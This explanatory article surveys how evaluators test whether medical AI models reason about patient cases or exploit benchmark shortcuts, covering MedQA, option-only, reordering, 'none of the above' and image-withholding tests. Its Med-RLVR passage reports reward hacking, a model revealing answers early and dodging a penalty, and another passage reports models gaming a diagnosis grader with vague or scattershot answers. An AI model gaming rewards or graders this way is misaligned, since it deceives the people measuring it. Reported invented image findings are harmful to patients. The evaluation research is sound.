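# How to test whether a medical AI system reasons about patients or exploits the test

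## What medical test scores measure and how shortcuts enter

Developers of medical AI usually test their systems on the exams that doctors take. Most of these systems are large language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text to answer prompts in words. Exam questions suit them because the question is text, the answer is one letter, and a computer can mark thousands of answers in minutes. Researchers compare systems using a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with an answer key. The typical medical item is a vignette, a short written patient case that ends in a question, followed by the correct option and several wrong ones, called distractors.

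Much of the research on whether medical AI systems reason relies on one benchmark, MedQA. In *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) gathered its questions from mock tests and from medical licensing examinations in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan, all free to read online. The English part follows the US Medical Licensing Examination and has 12,723 questions, of which 1,273 are kept for scoring (the test split). Jin and colleagues shuffled the options and deleted one wrong option at random from each question, leaving four options and a chance level (the accuracy expected from random guessing) of 25%.

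Of 100 sampled English questions, 98 described a patient. In one, a 27-year-old man has pain on urination after unprotected sex on holiday. His urine contains white cells but grows nothing in culture, and the correct answer is chlamydia. The vignette also mentions his insulin pump and his mother's rheumatoid arthritis, which the examinee has to recognize as irrelevant. Other questions take two steps. In one, a 57-year-old man has weakness in one arm and one leg, and the options are genes, tissue types and a virus. The examinee must first diagnose amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (a fatal disease of the motor nerves) and then recall which mutation can cause it.

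In 2020 the best program Jin and colleagues tried got 36.7% of the English test questions right. Current models score near the maximum. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) report 94.7% for the two best of fourteen models, compared with a human pass mark of 60% and an expert score of 87%. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) measured 96.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 95.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Fable 5, a later Anthropic model, refused 17.4% of the questions and got 96.6% of the rest right, which gives a score of 79.7% if refusals count as errors. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, still leads Vals AI's public *MedQA* leaderboard (2026) with 96.5%, but Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models because scores have saturated.

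The ceiling is partly specific to this examination. On MedMCQA, a benchmark of questions from Indian medical entrance examinations, Nananukul and Kejriwal's best models reached 83.8%, below the expert score of 90%.

### From a score to a claim about reasoning

A score of 95% means that a system chose the answer marked correct on 19 of every 20 questions. The claim that it can reason about patients needs separate evidence. Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for how well the evidence supports a particular interpretation of a score. Cronbach and Meehl introduced the idea in 1955 for attributes such as depression, which no instrument measures directly, and Samuel Messick later argued that all other kinds of evidence about a test's validity contribute to it.

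With human candidates the step from score to competence has decades of study behind it. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, see no compelling reason to assume that it carries over to language models, and they tried to measure whether it does. For each MedQA question they took the correct drug or diagnosis and searched a hospital's records for ten doctors' notes in which the same drug or diagnosis appeared in the assessment and plan. Then they computed

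α = P(model is right on the matched record | model is right on the exam question).

If MedQA predicted performance on records perfectly, α would be close to 1. GPT-4 scored 71% on the exam questions and 28% on the records. Its α was 0.29, so answering an exam question correctly hardly raised its odds of being right about the matched patient. Llama 3, an open model from Meta, scored lower than GPT-4 on the exam (54%) but much higher on the records (48%).

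These numbers call for some caution because GPT-4 left many of the records unanswered, two patients who share a diagnosis can otherwise have little in common, and both models are now old. The experiment is more useful for showing that one can check a benchmark this way than for judging current systems. The concern also applies outside medicine. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, warns that when construct validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading.

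"Reasoning" also needs a definition, because this literature uses the word loosely. *Critique of impure reason* (Sim and Chen, 2025) separates the reasoning outcome, the conclusion a system reaches, from reasoning behaviour, the flow of logic that leads there. Accuracy measures the outcome. To describe the behaviour, *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) borrows a model from the study of how doctors think. The clinician generates candidate diagnoses from the first findings (abduction), works out what each would show or which test would tell them apart (deduction), and weighs the accumulated evidence to settle on the most likely one (induction), repeating the process when a result does not fit.

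An invented question shows the steps. A 31-year-old woman has had palpitations, a tremor and weight loss for three weeks. She gave birth four months ago and is bottle-feeding. Her thyroid gland is slightly enlarged and painless, and her eyes look normal. Blood tests show too much thyroid hormone, and a scan shows that the gland takes up almost no radioactive iodine. What is the most likely diagnosis?

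- A. Graves' disease
- B. Postpartum thyroiditis, with leakage of stored thyroid hormone
- C. Toxic adenoma
- D. Toxic multinodular goitre

The possible diagnoses are Graves' disease (an immune attack that makes the gland overproduce hormone), an inflammation that can follow childbirth, and overactive nodules. An overproducing gland soaks up iodine to make hormone, whereas an inflamed gland leaking stored hormone does not, so the scan points to B. The case would be much less clear without the scan, because Graves' disease is common in young women and can also appear after a birth.

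### Four ways to the right letter

A system can also reach B without any of this. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions, such as real use. In a medical exam, a shortcut is a signal that lets a system pick the right answer without the evidence or inference the question was meant to test.

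An ordinary test split cannot expose a shortcut, as Geirhos and colleagues show with a toy example. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network learned the positions, so it did very well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than guessing once the shapes moved. MedQA's test questions are a random tenth of the same pool as its training questions, so any habits of the question writers appear in both.

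Option cues are the oldest kind of shortcut. In the thyroid question, B is the longest option, the only one that includes a mechanism, and the only one that repeats the word "thyroid" from the case. Someone who knows no medicine but has taken many exams might well choose B.

Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. If the thyroid question had appeared on a revision website with its answer, a model trained on that page might produce B after reading one sentence. MedQA is highly vulnerable to contamination because its questions were online before anyone collected them, and Vals AI notes that models may have trained on the public dataset. Contamination does not prove that a model used what it had seen, and checks for it are indirect while developers keep their training data secret. But as Nananukul and Kejriwal point out, a model earns the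 same mark whether it reasons through the case, recognises the option or remembers the question.

Frequency associations are harder to separate from knowledge. Textbooks often mention childbirth and postpartum thyroiditis together, so a model can pair them and ignore the scan. It would be correct in this case, but it would also answer B if the scan showed high iodine uptake, when Graves' disease would be the better answer. Jin and colleagues built a crude version of such a system as a baseline. It counted how often words and phrases from the question occurred within ten words of those from each option in a collection of medical textbooks, then picked the option with the strongest average association. It scored 31.1%, six points above chance. Raw co-occurrence therefore gave little advantage over guessing on MedQA in 2020, though a modern language model has learned far subtler associations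 than a ten-word window can catch.

The last way shortcuts can enter is through training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and is adjusted to increase its reward. *Med-RLVR* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a small, 3-billion-parameter model this way on MedQA's training questions. The model had to write its chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that precedes an answer, in a marked "thinking" part and then give a letter. Output in the wrong format received −1, a wrong letter 0 and the right letter 1. The reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning, so answering B to the thyroid question would receive 1 whether the model had explained the iodine scan correctly or written nonsense.

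Partway through training, the model began to start its thinking with an answer, such as "The correct answer is C", and justify it afterwards. Its thinking also became much shorter. Zhang and colleagues added a penalty for this, but the model then revealed the answer early using other wordings. Later, it put its reasoning before the thinking section. By the end of training, most of the reasoning was back in the thinking section, though some examples still showed the exploit. Zhang and colleagues saw similar patterns in a 7-billion-parameter model. They suspect that a short list of options encourages this behaviour because there are few answers to guess among.

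A model that states its answer first may still have chosen it on medical grounds, and nobody tested whether this one relied on cues in the answer options. On health questions from a different benchmark, the model trained with the reward scored about 8 percentage points higher than a version trained by imitation on the same questions and answers. Zhang and colleagues speculate that the imitation-trained version probably relied on shortcuts. The experiment shows only that a model rewarded just for the answer letter can write reasoning that it does not use to find the answer.

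Models can still exploit a test that asks for a written diagnosis instead of a multiple-choice letter. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that added rare diseases to every case on the chance that one would match, and others that gave diagnoses so broad that the automatic grader accepted them for many diseases. The remedy was a penalty that applies, for instance, when an answer also matches most of the related but wrong diagnoses recorded for the original case, a sign that the answer is too vague to be useful.

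### Older versions of the problem

Examiners knew about shortcuts long before language models existed. Guides for writers of medical questions warn against correct options that are longer than the rest, wrong options that do not fit the grammar of the question, and words that occur in both the case and the answer, because candidates with good exam technique pick up on these cues. Educational research describes a related notion, surface learning, in which students learn a chapter by rote without understanding it. Geirhos and colleagues note that surface learning tends to help on typical multiple-choice exams.

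Language researchers found the problem around 2018. In natural language inference, a program reads two sentences and decides whether the first (the premise) implies the second. Several groups hid the premise and found that programs still did far better than chance. The people who wrote the false second sentences had often used words like "nobody" and "never", so programs could predict the answer from those words alone.

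The best-known medical example of a shortcut is a program for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays, described by Geirhos and colleagues. It did well on scans from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token that radiographers place in the picture. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, the program could make reasonably good predictions while learning little about lungs. In 2021, DeGrave and colleagues found the same sort of failure in programs for detecting Covid-19 on chest X-rays.

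### What a reasoning system should do

Geirhos and colleagues also tell a story about rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences of colour, despite having poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and the ability vanished once the experimenters controlled for smell. The experimenters discovered this without examining the rats' brains, and most tests of medical AI work in the same way. The evaluator changes the input and records the output. Such tests can show whether a system behaves as a reasoner would, but they do not observe the reasoning. Even a chain of thought is text the model has written, and gives no direct view of how it computed the answer.

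An evaluator should not count every quick association as cheating. Experienced doctors recognise many conditions, such as shingles, at a glance and only work through the alternatives when something does not fit. The evaluator should check whether the system is responding to a feature of the disease or of the test, and whether contrary evidence can still change its answer. Similarly, Geirhos and colleagues observe that people recognise an object faster in its usual surroundings but depend on those surroundings much less than neural networks do.

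With that allowance, the working definition of clinical reasoning yields four predictions that someone can check from outside.

1. A system that reasons should need the evidence. Without the iodine scan it should do worse on cases like the thyroid one, and without the whole vignette it should have little left but guesswork.
2. Its answer should hold under changes that do not matter and move under changes that do. The woman may become an accountant and the options may trade places, and the diagnosis stays. If the iodine uptake is high, it should change to Graves' disease. If the evaluator replaces option B with "None of the other answers", the system should choose that.
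3. It should cope with unfamiliar cases. Suppose a whole household develops the woman's symptoms after eating from one side of beef, and their glands take up no iodine either. Few textbooks pair beef with palpitations, but a system that understands what the scan means can work out that the hormone is coming from outside the body, and may then ask whether the butcher left the animal's thyroid in the meat.
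4. Its reasons should be sound, and they should be what produced the answer. These can come apart: a model that settles on B and then writes a faultless paragraph about iodine has given a good reason that played no part in its choice.

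## Testing whether the answer options give the answer away

The answer options are the only part of an exam question that doesn't come from a patient, so they are a sensible place to start looking for shortcuts. Hiding the question or shuffling the options requires only running the benchmark again. Replacing or removing options takes more work, because a clinician has to check the altered questions or someone has to mark free-text answers.

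### Showing only the options

In the easiest test to run, the evaluator hides the vignette and the question and asks the model to choose an option anyway. If the options contain no clues, the model should score about 25% on four-option questions. *ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) reports results for three models. On MedQA, GPT-5-mini scored 44.1%, GPT-OSS-120B (an open model from OpenAI) 39.0% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 38.8%. On MedMCQA, they scored between 36.6% and 41.4%.

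The same models get between 91% and 94% on the full MedQA questions, so the options alone do not explain their scores. Still, 14 to 19 points above chance is a lot without seeing the question. Some of that gain may come from memory, because the prompt told the models that they had been trained on the test and should recall the answer. A model that recognised a set of options would gain as much as one that spotted a cue in them.

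Picking whichever option was most often correct in MedMCQA's training questions explains little of the gain. Mantha (2026), in *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions*, tested this rule, which never reads the question, and it scored 28.1%, three points above chance.

A high options-only score does not always mean that a question is badly written. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) explains why with a question whose options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might take a shortcut and pick the can because it is the only drink. Or it might infer that the hidden question is about recycling, because the other three things do not degrade, and pick the can for that reason. Balepur and colleagues worry much less about the second case, because the model has in effect worked out the question and answered it.

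Their toolkit separates the two by having models guess the question as well as the answer. Three models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) are given only the options. Each reasons in writing, chooses an option and guesses the question. A judge model (a language model that grades another model's output) then compares the guessed question with the real one. The toolkit flags a shortcut if the models' majority vote is correct but the guessed question does not match. On 271 questions labelled by hand, GPT-5 as judge agreed with the human label 82% of the time, compared with 64% for a rule that never flagged anything.

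When Balepur and colleagues set aside the cases where the models had inferred the question, the share of suspect questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, dropped from 83% to 6%. They flagged 12% of the questions in MMLU, a collection of exam questions that includes several medical subjects. They did not audit a dedicated medical benchmark, so there is no such figure for MedQA.

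Cocchieri and colleagues print two examples of GPT-5-mini's reasoning that show the distinction in medicine. In one, the options were a foot brace, fusion of the forefoot, reassurance, and surgery on the joint capsules of the foot. The model correctly guessed that the hidden question was about metatarsus adductus, an inward-turning foot in babies that usually corrects itself, and correctly chose reassurance. In the other, the options were four lengths of time, and the hidden question was how quickly alginate (a dental impression material) sets at 20 degrees. The model based its answer on suxamethonium, a muscle relaxant that lasts three to four minutes, and still chose the correct option.

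The alginate answer is a lucky guess. The foot answer looks like inference, but reassurance is also the only option that isn't a treatment, so someone looking for the odd one out would pick it too. The model's written explanation cannot prove which method it used.

A model may also guess the hidden question correctly because it has seen it before. Nananukul and Kejriwal use almost the same exercise as a rough test of contamination, and their strongest models reconstructed about one question in four from the options. They treat this as a possible sign of memorisation, whereas Balepur and colleagues excuse it as inference. Neither team requires the original wording, so a well-informed model could succeed without having seen the question. A stricter check would look for details that the options do not imply, such as the patient's age or an unrelated illness. Memorisation probably does not explain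 the scores, though, because accuracy was about as high on the questions that the models could not reconstruct.

### Reordering the options

Shuffling the options shows whether a model tends to choose a particular position. A model that picks A whenever it is unsure gains marks on questions where A is correct and loses them elsewhere. The evaluator can run a four-option test four times, placing the correct option in a different position each time. Averaging the four scores cancels out the tendency, and the differences between them show how strong it is.

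Cocchieri and colleagues ran a simpler version in which the correct option was always D, the least common answer in both MedQA and MedMCQA. The larger models' scores hardly changed. On MedQA, GPT-5-mini went from 94.4% to 94.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 91.4% to 91.2%. Some small models' scores dropped. MediPhi, a medical model from Microsoft with 3.8 billion parameters, fell from 56.7% to 48.2% on MedMCQA.

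Position therefore does not explain the high scores of the larger models. The test is still worth running on small models, which hospitals are most likely to run on their own computers. But it cannot detect cues in the wording, because those move with the option. In the thyroid question from the previous section, postpartum thyroiditis would be the longest option in any position.

### Replacing the correct option

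The evaluator can also remove the wording cues by replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers" (NOTA). The other three options are still wrong, so NOTA becomes the right answer. In the thyroid question, a system could no longer match childbirth with postpartum thyroiditis and would have to rule out Graves' disease and both kinds of overactive nodule.

Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, proposed this as a method that works for any subject. They tested it on 13,346 MMLU questions and on 950 questions from Spanish university entrance exams that had never been published. Models lost an average of 57% of their accuracy on MMLU and 50% on the private exams. On the English MMLU questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo dropped from 66% to 9%, while a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 dropped only from 72% to 60%. Memorised questions cannot be the main cause,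 because the models lost half their accuracy even on the private exams, which they could not have seen. Sánchez Salido and colleagues do, however, see the larger loss on the public questions as a sign of contamination.

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known medical version of this test in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They sampled 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option in each with NOTA. A clinician then confirmed that NOTA was the right answer in 68 of them. Six models answered these 68 questions in their original and modified forms, with a prompt for a chain of thought each time. Two of the models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before they answer.

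| Model | Original questions | With NOTA | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.65% (63 of 68) | 83.82% (57) | 8.82 |
| o3-mini | 95.59% (65) | 79.41% (54) | 16.18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.24% (60) | 61.76% (42) | 26.47 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.65% (63) | 58.82% (40) | 33.82 |
| GPT-4o | 85.29% (58) | 48.53% (33) | 36.76 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.88% (55) | 42.65% (29) | 38.24 |

(The text of the article attaches the falls of the middle three models to the wrong names. Those in its table match the table's own counts.)

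Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons should do equally well on both forms, since both require the same clinical reasoning. They conclude from the drops in performance that the models rely on familiar answer patterns, and that such systems should only support clinicians under human oversight.

The design has a weakness, though, because NOTA was the right answer to all 68 altered questions. A model that tends to avoid that option would lose marks however well it reasoned, and one that tends to choose it would gain them.

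There are good reasons to suspect that models habitually avoid NOTA. Sánchez Salido and colleagues point out that "none of the others" is common in exams but seldom the correct answer, so a model trained on exam questions could learn to ignore it. Some of their models scored below chance, which ignorance alone would not explain, because random guessing would still pick NOTA a quarter of the time. When Cocchieri and colleagues made the same replacement in MedQA questions, MedGemma-4B, a small medical model from Google, chose NOTA only 4.7% of the time. A tempting wrong option could also pull a model below chance, but they tested models with the question hidden too, so there was no case to make a wrong option tempting. In that test, GPT-OSS-120B chose NOTA 14.5% of the time, GPT-5-mini 3.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.8%. The instruction to recall the answer from memory may have lowered these figures,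 since NOTA was not in the original questions.

A control would settle much of this. The evaluator takes the same questions, keeps the correct option, and replaces one of the wrong options with NOTA. Llama 3.3 70B chose NOTA in 43% of the questions where NOTA was correct. If it also chose NOTA in 40% of the questions where NOTA was wrong, its choice would barely depend on whether NOTA was correct. If it did so in only 1%, it would be distinguishing the two cases, but with a high threshold for rejecting every other option. The published experiment is consistent with either result. Neither Bedi and colleagues nor Sánchez Salido and colleagues ran this control, and it is not among the variants in ReMedQA.

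Results from doctors would also help. The guidelines for exam writers that Balepur and colleagues use advise against "none of the above" and list it among features that can mislead candidates. A doctor who has sat dozens of exams where the correct answer was always listed might also hesitate to choose it. Bedi and colleagues had no human participants, so it is unknown how much doctors' scores would have fallen on the same 68 questions.

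Deleting the correct option may still leave a reasonable answer, because many medical questions ask for the best answer, such as the most appropriate next step. This is presumably why the clinician's check removed 32 of 100 questions. Cocchieri and colleagues kept 1,259 of MedQA's 1,273 test questions, so they cannot have filtered theirs as strictly. Both teams tested Llama 3.3 70B, whose score fell from 80.9% to 42.7% on the checked questions and from 83.1% to 41.7% on the larger set. Faulty questions therefore do not seem to account for much of the fall, at least for this model.

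Newer models' scores still drop. GPT-5-mini fell from 94.4% to 72.4% on MedQA in Cocchieri and colleagues' version. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, the newest of which was GPT-5.2, and all of them did worse when they had to reject every option than when they had to find the correct one. On difficult published cases from the medical journal JAMA, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the Above" about half the time and a wrong diagnosis the other half.

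Guo and colleagues then reworded the replacement option, "None of the Above". GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" in only 25% of cases and "I need assistance" in 20%. These options are not quite equivalent to the original, because ruling out three diagnoses justifies "None of the Above" better than "I don't know". But the cases and the wrong options were identical, so half of the model's apparent ability to reject the wrong options depended on how the replacement was worded.

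A large fall on a NOTA test shows that a model's success depended on having an acceptable answer on the list, but not that the model cannot reason about the case. A small fall is easier to interpret. DeepSeek-R1 still scored 83.8%, even though the original answer was no longer there to recognise and any habit of avoiding NOTA would have lowered its score.

### Removing the options

The evaluator can avoid the problem with NOTA by removing the options and asking for a written answer. *ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two formats on 1,035 diagnostic cases from five datasets, 600 of them from MedQA. The models received each case in parts over several turns and gave a diagnosis at the end, either with options or without. Seven models averaged 76.9% with options and 57.0% without. Every model did worse without options on every dataset. Qwen3-4B, a small general model, fell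 the most, from 79% to 25% on a set of public dermatology cases.

Some of this fall is inevitable, since a model that does not know the answer can still guess from a list. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses at random among *n* options on the rest, its expected score is

score with options = k + (1 − k)/n.

With *k* = 0.57 and four options, this gives 0.57 + 0.43/4 = 0.6775, or about 68%. The models scored nine points higher. With the options shown, they correctly answered about 46% of the cases they would otherwise have missed (19.9 of 43 points), compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. This is close to the 50% they would get if they could always rule out two wrong options and guessed between the other two.

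Guessing alone does not explain the gap. The extra nine points could come from a shortcut based on cues in the options, as the options-only scores suggest, but they could also come from incomplete medical knowledge. A model with incomplete knowledge may still be able to rule out two of the diagnoses, or select a disease from the list that it failed to produce without one. Doctors do this too, though with a real patient they have to think of the disease first.

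The more serious objection is that many exam questions have several defensible answers once the options are removed. In the thyroid case, a doctor might write "painless thyroiditis" or "destructive thyroiditis". Both describe what is happening in the gland, but a marker looking for "postpartum thyroiditis" might reject them. Other questions make no sense without their options. Cocchieri and colleagues give the example of a MedMCQA question that asks how bacteria in a biofilm resist antibiotics "by all of the following except".

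Fang and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to decide which of the original options, if any, each written diagnosis matched. Two resident physicians reviewed 70 of these decisions. They agreed with GPT-5-mini on 80.7% of their ratings but confirmed only 68.7% of the matches it had accepted, so the true score without options may be lower than 57.0%. Because the physicians also had to choose from the original options, they could catch diagnoses that GPT-5-mini had misread but couldn't judge whether a diagnosis missing from the list was reasonable.

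Nananukul and Kejriwal found a larger fall, from 82.3% to 50.9% on average across fourteen models. The two medically specialised models, both versions of MedGemma, lost the most. But they removed the options from all of their 1,000 MedMCQA questions. When Cocchieri and colleagues screened that benchmark, they discarded more than a quarter of the questions because these did not work without options. At that rate, about a tenth of the 2,576 questions in Nananukul and Kejriwal's test had no fair free-text version, which could account for up to about ten of the 31 points.

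Scores without answer options depend heavily on the test method. GPT-5-mini scored 94.4% on MedQA with options in both ROUNDS and ReMedQA, but without options it scored 75.0% in ROUNDS and 90.1% in ReMedQA. The cases were not identical, and ROUNDS presented them in instalments and used a lower reasoning setting. ReMedQA also used a second judge, which could accept a correct answer that matched none of the options. ReMedQA sent at most a tenth of the answers to this judge, so it can explain no more than ten points of the 15-point gap between the studies.

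In ReMedQA, small models often did better without options. MedGemma-4B, for example, rose from 65.7% to 73.0% on MedQA. Cocchieri and colleagues suggest that wrong options confuse small models. Lenient marking could also raise scores on free-text answers, and a medical expert who reviewed 200 of the second judge's decisions found about 81% of them fully correct. Before treating a drop in score as a measure of how much the options helped, an evaluator should have clinicians mark a sample of the free-text answers without showing them the options.

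### Combining the variants

A model can do well on each of these tests and still get different questions right each time. ReMedQA was built to detect this. It presents every question in seven forms:

- the standard question
- the correct option moved to D
- the options without letters
- the options numbered I to IV
- an instruction to select the three wrong options
- the correct option replaced with "None of the provided options"
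- the question without options.

Cocchieri and colleagues then calculate two scores. ReAcc is the percentage of questions that a model answers correctly in all seven forms. ReCon is the percentage for which it gives the same answer in all seven, right or wrong. To compare the forms, they translate each response back into one of the original options, so choosing "None of the provided options" counts as choosing the option it replaced.

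These are some of the results on MedQA, in per cent:

| Model | Standard | NOTA form | No options | ReAcc | ReCon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 94.4 | 72.4 | 90.1 | 65.9 | 68.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.8 | 73.0 | 89.6 | 62.4 | 67.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.4 | 58.1 | 88.5 | 47.6 | 50.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.1 | 41.7 | 83.1 | 34.0 | 37.9 |
| MedGemma-4B | 65.7 | 4.7 | 73.0 | 2.5 | 5.8 |

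GPT-5-mini scored highest across ReMedQA's three source benchmarks, with a ReAcc of 58.0% and a ReCon of 62.8%. Medical training did not help MedGemma-4B, which averaged 3.3% on ReAcc, compared with 6.3% for Gemma-3-4B, the general model it was built from.

Most of the drop from 94.4% to 65.9% comes from one form, so it is weaker evidence of erratic behaviour than it seems. ReAcc cannot exceed a model's lowest score on any one form, which for GPT-5-mini is 72.4% on the NOTA form. If its mistakes on the seven forms were unrelated, ReAcc would be the product of the seven scores, about 46%. The actual 65.9% is much closer to the 72.4% maximum, so GPT-5-mini mostly fails on the same questions from one form to the next.

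Without the NOTA form, its ReAcc on MedQA rises to 81.9% and its ReCon to 86.7%. The headline result is therefore subject to the doubts about whether models avoid NOTA out of habit. MedGemma-4B's ReAcc rises even more sharply, from 2.5% to 26.5%, but that is still far below its 65.7% on the standard questions, so its answers are unstable even without NOTA.

Even the remaining forms do not all measure medical ability. Numbering the options I to IV instead of A to D leaves the medical content unchanged, but it cut GPT-5-mini's score on MedMCQA from 82.5% to 67.8%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell only from 82.1% to 81.3%. GPT-5-mini may have mixed up the numerals, or the scoring program may have misread its replies, and ReAcc counts either as a failure on the question. Anyone who reports ReAcc should also publish the score for each form.

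## Testing whether a model uses the medical image

Many medical questions include a picture, such as an X-ray or a photograph of a rash. Multimodal models, which accept pictures as well as text, can answer these questions by reading the picture, but they can also answer from the patient's history, from memory, or from cues in the answer options like those in the previous section.

Suppose the thyroid question showed the iodine scan as a picture instead of describing the result. An evaluator could then find out what a model relies on by changing the question in four ways:

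- Withhold the picture and keep everything else. The recent birth still hints at postpartum thyroiditis, so a model could do well here without being able to read a scan.
- Keep only the picture and the options. The history can no longer help.
- Swap the picture for one in which the whole gland takes up iodine. Graves' disease, until now a distractor, becomes the right answer.
- Repair a suspected cue. The correct option is the longest, so the evaluator lengthens a wrong one and checks whether the score drops.

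The first two are partial-input tests, in which the evaluator withholds something that the question should need.

### Withholding the image

Researchers at Microsoft and their collaborators ran the best-known set of these tests and released a preprint in September 2025. In June 2026, Topol (2026), a cardiologist on the team, announced that *Nature Medicine* had published the study. He said of the models, "They're not ready." The figures below come from the preprint. The journal version seems to cover at least one more model, because Topol also names Claude 3.5 in his announcement, and it is missing from the preprint's results tables.

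The team first removed the images from two collections of published cases. On 1,141 questions from JAMA's Clinical Challenge, GPT-5 scored 86.6% with the images and 82.9% without them. On 743 questions from the Image Challenge of the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), its score fell further, from 80.9% to 67.6%.

A small drop like the one on JAMA can mean that the model ignores images or that the questions don't need them. To find out what the benchmarks require, the team asked three board-certified clinicians to rate each one on ten three-point scales. Five scales covered reasoning, such as the number of steps and the amount of uncertainty, and five covered the image, including whether someone could answer without it. The clinicians agreed well on that last scale (a kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance) and less well on how much visual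 detail a question needs (0.67).

NEJM questions rated high on both reasoning and visual demands. JAMA questions need a lot of reasoning but can mostly be answered from the text alone. VQA-RAD, a set of short questions about radiology images, depends on the image but needs little inference, and OmniMedVQA rated low on both reasoning and visual demands. An average over these benchmarks would therefore mix different abilities, and a model's average could rise without the model getting better at reading images.

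A rating for a whole benchmark does not say which of its questions need the picture. The most informative test used 175 NEJM questions that clinicians had judged to need it. Each has five options, so chance level is 20%. These are the scores in per cent:

| Model | With image | Without image | Without image, options reordered | Without image, all distractors replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.3 | 37.7 | 32.0 | 20.0 |
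| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4 | 37.1 | 33.1 | 17.1 |
| o3 | 61.7 | 37.7 | 31.4 | 20.0 |
| o4-mini | 58.9 | 33.7 | 33.7 | 17.1 |
| GPT-4o | 46.3 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 2.3 |

GPT-5 answered 116 of the 175 questions correctly with the image and 66 without it, whereas guessing would give about 35. Without the image, it kept 38% of its advantage over chance (17.7 of 46.3 percentage points). So GPT-5 does use the images, but its score of 66.3% overstates how much it gets from them.

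### Scoring a refusal

GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without the image because it often declined to choose an option. It got 6 questions right, far fewer than it would have by guessing. Its 43-point drop, the largest in the table, therefore doesn't show that it relies on the image more than the other models do.

When a question refers to a missing image, the best response is to decline to answer. An evaluator who marks refusals as errors gives a model that declines a worse score than one that guesses, and may also conclude from the low score that the text contains no cues to the answer. GPT-4o might have found plenty of cues if it had answered.

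Leaving refusals out of the calculation doesn't solve the problem. A model that declines 150 questions and gets 15 of the other 25 right has an accuracy of 60% on those it answered, but it may have answered only where the text gave something away. A third method credits each refusal with the mark that a guess would earn on average:

adjusted score = (right answers + refusals ÷ number of options) ÷ number of questions.

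If all of GPT-4o's other 169 replies were refusals, its adjusted score would be (6 + 33.8) ÷ 175, or 22.7%, close to chance. The adjustment makes it easier to compare models that decline to answer with models that guess, but it assumes that a model forced to answer would have guessed blindly.

When the image is removed, it is better to report right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately, and then repeat the test with an instruction to choose an answer. The first run shows how the model behaves without the image, and the second shows how well it can answer from the text alone. When the image is included, a refusal should count as a failure to answer.

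The Microsoft team also let the models decline to answer by replacing one wrong option with "unknown". This was arguably the honest choice without the image, but the original answer still counted as correct. GPT-5's score without the image rose from 37.7% to 42.9%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 37.1% to 45.7%. Each score would have risen to about 45% if the model had never chosen "unknown" and had picked the other options in the same proportions as before, so both models seem to have treated "unknown" mostly as an option to eliminate. The score for o3 fell slightly, to 34.3%.

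### Describing images that do not exist

A model may invent the details of a missing image instead of declining to answer. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images and sent them to models without any images. One question was what type of fracture was visible in "this chest X-ray". They counted a reply as a mirage if it described visual details without expressing doubt or noting that the image was missing. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. With the extra instructions that evaluators commonly add to prompts, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

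The invented findings were often serious. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of image without supplying the images, repeating each request 200 times. "Normal" and replies without a diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases outnumbered them overall. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A patient whose photograph failed to upload could therefore still receive a diagnosis of a serious disease.

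This behaviour also affects how an evaluator should run the no-image test. Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the same questions in two ways, either leaving out the image without comment or telling the model that it was missing and asking for a best guess. The model scored lower on all three benchmarks when told. They suggest that it becomes more cautious and stops using some of the patterns it otherwise picks up, though they did not examine its internal workings. Whatever the reason, telling a model that the image is missing may underestimate how many questions it can answer without it. The second run proposed above has this weakness, so evaluators need the first run as well.

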